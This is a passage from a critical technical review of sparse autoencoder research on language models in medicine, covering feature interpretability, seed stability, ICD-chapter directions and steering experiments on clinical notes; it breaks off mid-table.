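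Some of this advantage may arise because the medical SAEs had already trained on the test text or on text like it. They trained on 49 million tokens from a dataset of roughly 50 million, and the paper describes no separate test set. Every example also had the same layout, with the question first and then the options, answer and explanation. Comparing the SAEs on medical text from a new source would show how much of the advantage remains.

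### Why general dictionaries miss rare diseases

Training minimises the average error over all tokens. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, a feature therefore earns its place in a dictionary according to

value = share of tokens where it is active × error it removes each time

Suppose one feature responds to closing brackets in computer code and another to infectious mononucleosis, and both remove the same amount of reconstruction error each time they are active. If general text contains a code bracket on one token in 1,000 and mononucleosis on one in five million, the bracket feature removes 5,000 times as much error in total. In medical exam questions, mononucleosis might appear on one token in 50,000 and code brackets never, so a dictionary of the same size trained on those questions has room for a mononucleosis feature.

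Very common words stay common in medical text, so a medical dictionary still needs features for them. One feature that O'Neill and colleagues list responds to words such as "except" and "although". The room for medical features comes mostly from dropping subjects like programming and sport. A much larger general dictionary can still lack features for concepts the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60 per cent of them.

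O'Neill and colleagues tried to predict each reconstruction error from the original activation with a linear map. An accurate prediction suggests that the dictionary missed directions it could have learned. Errors from the medical dictionaries were less predictable than those from GemmaScope, which supports the idea that they had captured more of the available directions.

But the part of the variance that neither the dictionary nor the linear map could recover was larger for the medical SAEs. For example, a general dictionary might leave 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, of which a linear map recovers 15 points, while a medical one might leave 20 per cent, of which the map recovers only 2. The medical dictionary would then have the smaller total error, but 18 points would remain unrecovered, compared with 15 for the general one. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a medical dictionary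 of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. That seems too strong, since nobody has shown that the unrecovered part is irrelevant to medicine.

### What the labels and scores show

GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature from the passages that activated it. The F1 scores measure how well a language model could use the label to predict which other passages would activate the feature.

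| Medical dictionary | F1 | GemmaScope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in bone injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the ear | 0.91 | Images and imaging | 0.91 |

The medical features are far more interesting to a clinician than GemmaScope's, but the paper's ten medical examples and nine GemmaScope examples have the same average score, 0.95. A feature for "often" can score as well as one for a disease because it is just as easy to describe. The examples were also selected, so they can't show what share of either dictionary is clinically useful.

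One feature with a score of 0.97 responds to "prolapse" in passages about a heart valve and the uterus. It could represent an organ slipping out of place, or it could respond to the letters "lapse", which is the label it received. If it responds to the letters, it should also be active on "relapse" in a passage about leukaemia. The examples in the paper don't show which explanation is right.

The abstract also cites human evaluation as support, but the paper reports only automated scores. The discussion attributes more precise control of the model to steering experiments without presenting their results. It is still unclear whether clinicians would find these features easier to interpret.

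A medical dictionary also has gaps. Exam questions contain few of the abbreviations, headings and name placeholders that fill hospital notes, so an SAE trained on exam questions is unlikely to learn features for them. It may also miss behaviour that isn't specifically medical. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on chat data had features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on general pretraining text lacked them. An auditor investigating why a model declined to give a drug dose could likewise find no refusal features in a dictionary built from exam questions.

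### Testing features on words with two meanings

Even a dictionary with high explained variance may fail to distinguish two meanings of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this, built from 1,112 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in "outer space" and "space" between someone's teeth.

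For each sentence, they find the feature that is most active on the word. A dictionary passes if the top feature is the same for a pair with one meaning and different for a pair with two. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. They applied the test to three public dictionaries:

| Language model | One meaning, same feature | Two meanings, different features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
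| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

The Gemma dictionary comes from GemmaScope, the collection that O'Neill and colleagues used as their baseline. The dictionary did barely better than chance, and in 70 per cent of the pairs with two meanings, its top feature was the same for both meanings.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. Accuracy at layer 4 rose from 60 per cent with eight features per neuron to 67 per cent with 64, then fell slightly with 128. When they trained on sentences from the test's own source, a narrower domain than general web text, two uses of a word that shared a top feature were more likely to share a meaning. But two uses with the same meaning were less likely to share a top feature.

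### Why better reconstruction did not separate meanings

The original ReLU design, which uses an L1 penalty, had the best F1 score on this test. At layer 4 it scored 0.76, compared with at most 0.67 for JumpReLU and 0.66 for TopK. JumpReLU and TopK were both designed to improve on ReLU's trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

F1 treats "same meaning" as the positive answer, so a dictionary with the same top feature for every pair would score 0.67. The best JumpReLU score is almost exactly that, and this dictionary gave the same feature to nearly all the pairs with one meaning, but half of the pairs it matched had two meanings. The TopK result is less clear. Judging by its precision and recall, one TopK dictionary separated about 73 per cent of the pairs with two meanings at layer 4, far more than any of the public dictionaries, though F1 barely reflects this. The same setting separated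 only about a third of them at layer 6.

These dictionaries were also hardly sparse. The ReLU dictionary had 531 active features per token and the JumpReLU dictionaries had between 729 and 831, in a model with 768 neurons. O'Neill and colleagues aimed for as few as 20 active features per token. The designs may therefore rank differently in the sparser dictionaries that researchers usually study.

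There is still good reason to expect that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without separating a word's meanings. Suppose the activation for "discharge" has a component of length 10 that is present whenever the word appears, and a perpendicular component of length 3 for its meaning in context. The squared length is 100 + 9, so a dictionary with a single feature for the word could recover 92 per cent of it while treating leaving hospital and wound fluid as identical. Adding features for the two meanings would recover at most the remaining 8 per cent.

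The same example shows a weakness of the test. A dictionary might have one feature for the word, with a strength of 10, and one for each meaning, with a strength of 3. It would distinguish the meanings without error but fail the test, because the word feature would always be the strongest. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something other than meaning, and suggest comparing the whole set of active features.

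Their results across layers also show that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how well an SAE separates meanings. Separation improved from around the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward, even though reconstruction got worse with depth. Within a layer, SAEs trained on attention output separated meanings more often than those trained on MLP output or the residual stream, which fits attention's role in bringing in context.

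All the test words are everyday words. A literature search found no equivalent test of SAEs on ambiguous clinical abbreviations such as "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Such a test would need pairs of examples from similar notes. If every mitral stenosis example came from a cardiology clinic, a feature that responds to cardiology in general could pass the test without representing the abbreviation's meaning.

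### Measuring how well a feature separates concepts

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared features directly with the neurons they replace. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and GemmaScope dictionaries on five non-medical datasets, with concepts such as parts of speech and news topics.

They first listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how much the lists overlapped. For parts of speech, about 38 per cent of the top neurons were common to all four concepts, compared with 18 per cent of the top features in a dictionary of about 16,000. Choosing 80 units from a much larger set reduces overlap even by chance, but 18 per cent is still high for units that are supposed to be monosemantic.

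Overlap is a crude measure, because a unit could respond weakly to one concept and strongly to another. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of a unit's activations for each concept. For k concepts, the separability score is

D = √((H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is an equal mixture of all k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of spread in bits. Suppose a neuron always has the value 5 on asthma and 0 on fracture. Each distribution has an entropy of 0, the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, and D is 1. If the neuron has the same distribution for both concepts, D is 0. A layer's score is the average of D over all its units.

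| Dataset | Neurons | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Features score higher than neurons on all five datasets, and the larger dictionary always scores higher than the smaller one. But high separability doesn't guarantee monosemanticity in the usual sense. A neuron with the value 1 on asthma, 2 on sepsis, 3 on fracture and 4 on stroke would score a perfect 1 while responding to four unrelated conditions. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a unit with clearly distinct responses may still count as monosemantic, which is a looser definition. The score also depends on which concepts the researcher includes. Because it is calculated for one unit at a time, it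 can't detect a concept divided among many features. Radiology researchers have a separate measure for such concepts.

Rare features may inflate the SAE scores. A unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, so a feature active on a single token would count as perfectly separable. The average weights all features equally, and a large sparse dictionary is likely to contain many rare ones.

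They also tested how selectively they could remove a concept. One method, APP, multiplies an activation by 1 − π, where π is the estimated probability that the activation came from the target concept. If a value is four times as likely under asthma as under the only alternative, π is 0.8 and a fifth of the activation remains. They measured selectivity as the fall in accuracy or confidence on the target concept minus the average fall on the others. APP was more selective with features than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but setting the most active units to zero was more selective with features in only 19. Features thus seem to allow more precise edits, but many still carry information about other concepts, and setting them to zero destroys that information.

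### Different random seeds give different features

An SAE starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary simply listed the model's own concepts, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with different seeds. They matched the features of the two dictionaries and counted two matched features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

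Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared only 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations and shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

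Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results on the same problem. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared with other seeds. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and also required the encoder directions to match.

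Unstable features had less effect on the model's predictions than stable ones. Removing them changed little, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable features more often represented phrases and broader meanings. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8 per cent were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

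The type of SAE also affects how stable the features are. With JumpReLU, the design used for the medical dictionaries, 3 to 5 per cent of features were unstable and 60 to 62 per cent were stable. A ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but it explained less of the variance (0.83) than a TopK dictionary with about as many active features (0.89).

Many unstable features seem to be different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Suppose a model represents twenty stages and types of kidney disease as directions in a single plane. Any two directions that aren't parallel can describe every point in that plane, so one SAE may learn a pair that resembles "acute" and "severe" while another learns a pair halfway between them. Both pairs describe the same plane even though the individual features don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in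 artificial data, where twenty features confined to a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different seeds also occupied similar regions, though the researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

### When a model "has" a medical feature

The claim that a medical model "has a sepsis feature" can mean several things. It may mean only that one SAE contains a feature that responds to sepsis, at least in the text examined. To claim that the feature is a stable part of the model's activations, researchers would need to find it again in SAEs trained with other seeds. To claim that the model uses it, they would also need an intervention such as ablation. If one SAE has no sepsis feature, another might, and the model could still represent sepsis through a combination of other features. The number of features for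 a disease depends on the size of the dictionary and can also change with the seed.

A feature can get a convincing label even when the model has learned nothing about language. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still get high scores, probably because even a random network produces different activations for different words, but stability fell sharply. A medical feature with an F1 score of 1.00 could therefore reflect little more than the presence of the word "mononucleosis". Comparing it with features from a random model would help test this.

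O'Neill and colleagues note that SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features, but they don't report training their medical SAEs with a second seed. Their largest dictionaries had about a million features and were trained on only 49 million tokens. In the general models, larger dictionaries and shorter training were both associated with less overlap between seeds. Training on medical text could increase the overlap, because rare features were less likely to reappear with a new seed and diseases are less rare in medical text.

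Researchers can reduce the problem by training several SAEs and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way, and after brief further training they explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Such a dictionary would give a firmer basis for naming medical features, although selecting for stability could discard the feature for a rare disease if it appeared in only some of the runs.

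## Disease groups in eleven open models

Broad groups of diseases should be easier to find in a dictionary than single rare diseases. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) searched eleven open models for directions corresponding to whole ICD chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They then added these directions to the models' activations to see whether the answers changed.

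Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and six to Google's Gemma family, and they have between 4 and 30 billion parameters. II-Medical-8B, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B have had extra medical training. Most of the SAEs were public. The Qwen SAEs have 65,536 to 131,072 features and keep the 100 strongest, while the Gemma SAEs have 16,384 features and use JumpReLU.

### From discharge notes to a direction

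The notes are discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Coders give a hospital stay several codes, some copied from earlier visits or added for billing, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues labelled each note with only the ICD-9 chapter of its primary code. They capped each of the 17 chapters at 1,000 notes, which left 8,617. They used half the notes to find directions and choose settings, and the other half to measure the results. For models with 27 billion parameters or more, they used a subset of 4,334 notes.

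The published list of chapters contains errors. From the seventh entry on, the names and code ranges disagree. For example, "circulatory system" is listed with 460–519, the respiratory codes, and no entry is named for injuries. The counts per chapter also add up to 9,217. They fit the names better than the codes, since only 89 notes are listed for 390–459, the range for heart disease and stroke. Features for a consistent group of notes could still be found under a wrong name, but the models had to choose from this same list in the steering experiment.

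To build a chapter's direction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a note at one layer and passed the average through the SAE. This gave one list of feature strengths per note. The direction is

v = D(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ is the average list for notes in the chapter, m₀ is the average list for all other notes, and the columns of D are the feature directions. Suppose a feature for furosemide, a diuretic, has an average strength of 0.5 in circulatory notes and 0.1 elsewhere, and a feature for inhalers has 0.1 and 0.3. The circulatory direction is then 0.4 times the furosemide direction minus 0.2 times the inhaler direction. To measure how strongly an activation expresses the chapter, they project it onto v.

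A simpler method skips the SAE and subtracts the average activations themselves. The result is the raw difference of means, and the two directions are closely related:

v = v_raw − (e₁ − e₀)

Here e₁ and e₀ are the average reconstruction errors inside and outside the chapter. The SAE therefore removes the part of the raw difference that it can't reconstruct.

As one check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new SAE on II-Medical-8B and compared its chapter directions with those from the Qwen dictionary they had borrowed for that model, finding an average cosine similarity of 0.84. But given the relation described above, two dictionaries that both reconstruct activations well tend to give similar chapter directions even if their individual features differ, so the check doesn't show that the same features would reappear with another seed.

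### How well one feature separates a chapter

For each chapter, they also looked for the single feature that best separated its notes from all the others. At the best layer, these features had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A logistic-regression probe, which can use every number in the activation, reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so a single feature can come close to the probe. Gemma's scores may be lower partly because its dictionaries have only an eighth to a quarter as many features.

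The scores don't seem to depend on recognising individual patients. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept all of each patient's notes in the same half, the AUC for Qwen3-8B-Base fell only from 0.881 to 0.877.

When a chapter is rare, a feature with an AUC of 0.88 can still flag far more wrong notes than right ones. Such an AUC roughly corresponds to detecting 80 per cent of the 89 notes on sense organs while wrongly flagging 20 per cent of the rest. The feature would then find 71 of the right notes along with about 1,700 wrong ones.

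The AUC was almost the same at every depth, from the earliest layers on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as a "consistent, reusable circuit" running through the whole network. A simpler explanation is that the classifier relies on vocabulary. In the first layers, a token's activation is still close to its embedding, so the average over a note is close to a tally of its words. A note containing "stent", "furosemide" and "ejection fraction" is probably about the heart, and a classifier can learn that from the words alone. The summaries in the classification task also kept their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, which often gives the answer outright.

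Counting words can detect concepts almost as well as probing a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025; not the Wu of the coding study) tested ways of detecting 500 concepts in short texts. A classifier that used only word counts had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.940 for a probe on the model's activations. A language model wrote the texts, so their word choice may have been unusually predictable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report no word-count baseline for hospital notes, so it is hard to know how much of their 0.90 to 0.93 requires a language model.

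### Clinical meaning or vocabulary

They tested whether the features respond to more than disease names. For each chapter, they took the ten features with the highest AUC and counted how many were active in five kinds of text. The figures below are for the Qwen models.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discharge notes from the chapter | 10 |
| A diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
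| The chapter's title | 1.3–2.9 |
| Notes from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences on geography, sports and food | 0.016 or fewer |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative and not to isolated terms, but the pattern in the table could also come from vocabulary features. A discharge summary is far longer than a diagnosis, so any feature has many more chances to become active in it. For example, a feature for the word "furosemide" would be active in most heart-failure notes and inactive on the phrase "heart failure", which matches the table.

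The comparison with neighbouring chapters is more useful because both sides are full notes, but it is hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If a feature is active in every note from its own chapter and in 6 per cent of notes from the next one, its AUC for separating the two must be at least 0.94. The best features scored 0.80 to 0.92 against all other chapters. Either distant chapters are harder to tell apart than neighbouring ones, or the two tests use different definitions of "active".

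Next, they applied the directions, without refitting, to text from a collection of patient questions. They report how much of the separation above chance survived:

retention = (new AUC − 0.5) / (original AUC − 0.5)

Qwen3.5-27B did best, with an AUC of 0.815 on the new text and 0.868 on the original notes, a retention of 86 per cent. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 0.792 to 0.630 and retained 45 per cent. II-Medical-8B retained 76 per cent, but its AUC on the new text was only 0.646, so high retention does not always mean a strong result. The transfer is evidence that the directions capture more than the layout of one hospital's notes. It does little to rule out that they track shared vocabulary, since patients also write "asthma" and "inhaler".

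A better test would keep the vocabulary fixed and change the patient's condition. For example, it could compare notes about patients who have heart failure with notes that mention heart failure only to rule it out or only as family history. If the circulatory feature were equally active in both, it would be responding to the words rather than the condition.

Chapters are also much broader than diseases. The circulatory chapter includes heart attacks, strokes and varicose veins, while pneumonia and sepsis, which often occur together, are in different chapters. A model could separate all 17 chapters and still confuse a heart attack with a stroke. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose broad groups partly because feature absorption is worse for narrow concepts, but this choice means they can't tell whether the models represent individual diseases separately. Other researchers have studied that question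 with layer-by-layer maps.

### Steering the choice of chapter

In the main steering experiment, the model reads a discharge summary and chooses the chapter of the principal diagnosis from a list lettered A to Q. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the direction for the correct chapter to the activation of the final token and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They tried ten strengths, from −100 to 100, at every layer, chose the best combination of strength and layer on half of the summaries, and measured its effect on the other half.

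| Model | Layer | Strength | Baseline probability | Change (points) | 95% interval | Chapter-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 30 | 0.376 | 6.85 | 6.52 to 7.19 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 10 | 0.465 | 5.15 | 4.75 to 5.55 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 3 | 0.422 | 6.92 | 6.45 to 7.39 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 0.581 | 4.06 | 3.64 to 4.47 | 5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 0.111 | 7.80 | 6.95 to 8.67 | 6.4 |
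| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 100 | 0.099 | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.62 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 100 | 0.443 | 1.54 | 1.15 to 1.94 | 1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 100 | 0.483 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 100 | 0.321 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.36 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 100 | 0.553 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.36 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 100 | 0.496 | 1.93 | 1.54 to 2.31 | 2.5 |

In the Gemma names, "pt" marks a model trained only to predict text, and "it" marks one also trained to follow instructions. The baselines may be low partly because of the faulty chapter list. For example, a heart attack has the code 410, which matches letter G by code range but letter H by name.

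The last column gives the total change minus the average effect of random directions of the same length. It can be larger than the total change because random directions often lower the correct probability. In Gemma-3-4B-pt, the chapter direction raised the correct probability by 0.6 points and random directions lowered it by 3.5, so 3.5 of the 4.1 points in the chapter-specific effect come from the drop under random directions.

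A direction built from real notes may be harmless simply because it keeps activations close to values the model normally produces. The direction for a wrong chapter also does this, so it would be a fairer control than a random one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe such a control, and another in which they shuffle the chapter labels before building the directions, but they give no figures for either in this experiment.

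The steering results rule out the possibility that the chapter directions simply raise a letter's probability directly. The model has a direction that does this for each letter. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions were almost perpendicular to these letter directions (cosine 0.003), and adding the letter directions instead did not reproduce the effect. Steering also worked in reverse, since subtracting a chapter direction lowered the probability of the right letter.

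For the two Gemma-3-27B models, the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The push may have been too weak, because Gemma's activations are much larger than Qwen's. At the layer used in a later test, the typical difference between chapters had a length of 667 in Gemma-3-4B-it, compared with 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A push of strength 100 is about 15 per cent of that difference in the Gemma model, while a push of 30 is more than one and a half times the difference in the Qwen model. All six Gemma models did best at 100, the highest strength tested, and in early layers, where activations are smaller and a fixed push is larger relative to them. The smaller set of notes for these models also widened the intervals.

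A weak push can't be the whole explanation, though. In the text-prediction version of Gemma-3-27B, random directions of the same length lowered the probability of the correct answer by 3.2 points, so the push was strong enough to hurt performance. In the instruction-tuned version, neither kind of direction had much effect.

MedGemma-4B shows no chapter-specific effect because random directions helped it slightly more (0.9 points) than chapter directions did (0.6). Vaidyanathan and colleagues suspect that the cause is the dictionary, which they borrowed from Gemma-3-4B-it. Medical training may have changed the activations so that the old features no longer fit. This is plausible, but MedGemma-27B also had a borrowed dictionary and showed an effect of 2.5 points. An SAE trained on MedGemma-4B itself would show whether the borrowed dictionary is the cause.

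II-Medical-8B answered with the same letter for about 98 per cent of notes, and its accuracy of 6.2 per cent was barely above chance. Yet just before the answer, its activations had an average projection of 74 on the true chapter's direction and −4.9 on the others. In a separate run, adding the true direction raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135, while adding random directions raised it by only 0.016. So the activations contained information about the true chapter, but it rarely affected the answer.

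### Where a concept is readable and where steering works

In the Qwen models, steering worked best roughly 60 to 85 per cent of the way through the network, although probes and features could detect the chapter at every depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, going from the weakest to the strongest steering changed the probability of a correct answer by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others with nearly the same AUC. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the sensitive layers are where the model turns its internal result into words.

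The choice of strengths could also produce this pattern. In the same model, the projection onto the chapter directions grew 130-fold from the first layer to the last, but the experiment used the same ten strengths at every layer. The insensitive layers came later than the sensitive ones, so each strength was probably smaller relative to the activations there. Repeating the comparison with strengths scaled to each layer would show how much of the difference in sensitivity remains.

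*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found similar gaps in three models that handle several types of input. The best layer for a probe was between 29 and 100 per cent of the way through the model, while the best layer for steering was between 48 and 74 per cent. The paper proposes a rule that steering works where a concept is readable enough and enough layers remain to amplify the change. The rule correctly picked layer 20 for one model, but only after the researchers had tuned it to that model, and the tuned version did not require any remaining layers. For another model, the rule picked an early layer, but steering worked best nine layers later.

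*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found a wide gap in one speech model and almost none in another. In Whisper, probes for the speaker's sex were most accurate at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23, and a layer's probe accuracy was unrelated to how much steering helped there. In HuBERT, probes for the speaker's age were most accurate at layer 13 and steering helped most at layer 12. Layers with more accurate probes also tended to be better for steering.

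One possible cause is that later layers undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model along a probe's direction at a single layer and tracked the effect with probes at later layers. The effect disappeared within a few layers, but it lasted to the output when they steered a range of layers.

Information can also be present in a form that the model can't yet convert into words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final conversion into words to an intermediate layer. Across five groups of tasks, this method recovered nothing from layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Its accuracy on geography questions never exceeded 28 per cent, although a more flexible, nonlinear probe found the right answer every time.

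A third possibility is that the probe finds the wrong direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines three types of error that language models make on medical questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions from probes identified the error type with 51.2 per cent accuracy and directions from differences of means with 51.5 per cent, against about 35 per cent for a random control. The two sets of directions had quite different geometry, so a researcher can't use accuracy alone to choose which direction to push along.

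The gap could matter a great deal for patients. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers could detect clinical hazards from models' activations almost perfectly, more than 50 percentage points better than the models' own answers did. They tried four ways of using this information to correct triage mistakes. Only one corrected more errors than it introduced, and only at high strength. It fixed fewer than a quarter of the hazards the model had missed.

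### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Vaidyanathan and colleagues built their directions with SAEs despite evidence that simpler methods do better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 classification tasks and trained probes either on a model's activations or on a small set of SAE features, usually 16 or 128. To imitate a practical choice, they selected the best method for each task on validation data. Including SAE probes among the options slightly worsened the final result.

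The researchers expected SAEs to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit. On average, the SAEs gave no advantage in any of these conditions. They also often performed worse on new kinds of text. One feature detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French.

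A high AUC can also come from an incidental pattern in the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A chapter feature could likewise depend on a heading that one hospital department uses more than others.

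Wu, Arora and colleagues tested detection and steering on two Gemma-2 models. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score combines the three ratings.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
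| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Poor labels explain much of the SAEs' weakness in detection. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Similarly, the probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering the model to produce it.

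In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reached a more favourable result on the same benchmark. They matched features to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. For several topics, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but it still did worse than asking in the prompt. ICD codes could serve the same purpose as the tags, because people assign them for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

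Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a probe classifies notes better. They defend the SAE on the grounds that researchers can inspect its features one by one and follow them from token to token, and that its direction steers better than the raw difference of means. They compared the two directions in three Qwen models, using the same notes, layers and strengths:

| Strength | Qwen3-8B-Base: raw / SAE | II-Medical-8B: raw / SAE | Qwen3-30B-A3B: raw / SAE |
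|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | – |
| 10 | 0.3 / 1.7 | – | −2.9 / 0.9 |
| 30 | −0.5 / 3.8 | 2.5 / 3.0 | −15.3 / −5.3 |
| 100 | −15.9 / 0.3 | 4.9 / 7.3 | −35.7 / −35.3 |

The numbers are changes in the probability of the correct letter, in percentage points. The SAE direction did at least as well as the raw difference in every cell. Vaidyanathan and colleagues think that the raw difference also includes components that merely accompany a chapter, and that the SAE removes some of them. For this to explain the result, the removed part, e₁ − e₀ in the earlier formula, would have to contain more of these components than useful signal.

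The result is real, but it addresses a narrower question than AxBench did. AxBench tested a single SAE feature, whereas the SAE direction here is itself a difference of means, built with the same chapter labels and then filtered. All three models are from the Qwen family, while AxBench used Gemma. If Vaidyanathan and colleagues also chose the layers for their SAE direction, as in the main experiment, the comparison would favour it further.

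### Written diagnoses and clinicians' preferences

Choosing a letter is very different from clinical work, so they also steered three models while each wrote diagnoses for 1,624 notes. This time they scaled the steering to each model's activations and applied it at every token. The share of diagnoses in the correct chapter rose by 1.1 percentage points in Qwen3-8B-Base, 2.3 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 1.2 in Gemma-3-4B-it. Random directions did not help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the results worse.

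Steering also made some correct answers wrong. In Qwen3-8B-Base, 74 answers changed, and the net gain of 18 implies that about 46 became right and 28 became wrong. By the same estimate, 87 became right and 49 became wrong in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and 69 became right and 49 became wrong in Gemma-3-4B-it. Gemma's gain is not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.08), but the three gains together are.

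The method again requires someone to know the right chapter in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that hospitals often do, because they know which department is using the model. But a patient on a heart ward may turn out to have pneumonia, and steering towards the wrong chapter did harm. A hospital could instead simply name the department in the prompt. In the letter task, telling a model that it was a specialist in the relevant field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points in ten models. Part of that gain must come from the specialty narrowing down the answer. Telling a model the wrong specialty changed little.

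In the final experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether people prefer answers during which the relevant chapter was more active. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. It answered each question under three conditions: with no assigned role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in another field. To score each answer, the researchers averaged the projection onto the musculoskeletal direction over all tokens and subtracted the mean projection over all 17 chapters. Before collecting ratings, they predicted that raters would prefer the answer with the higher score.

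Two raters, a senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student, compared answers without knowing which role had produced them. They made 228 judgements on 38 cases, and 34 of the judgements were ties.

| Comparison | Preferred | Agreement with prediction | Agreement, larger-gap half |
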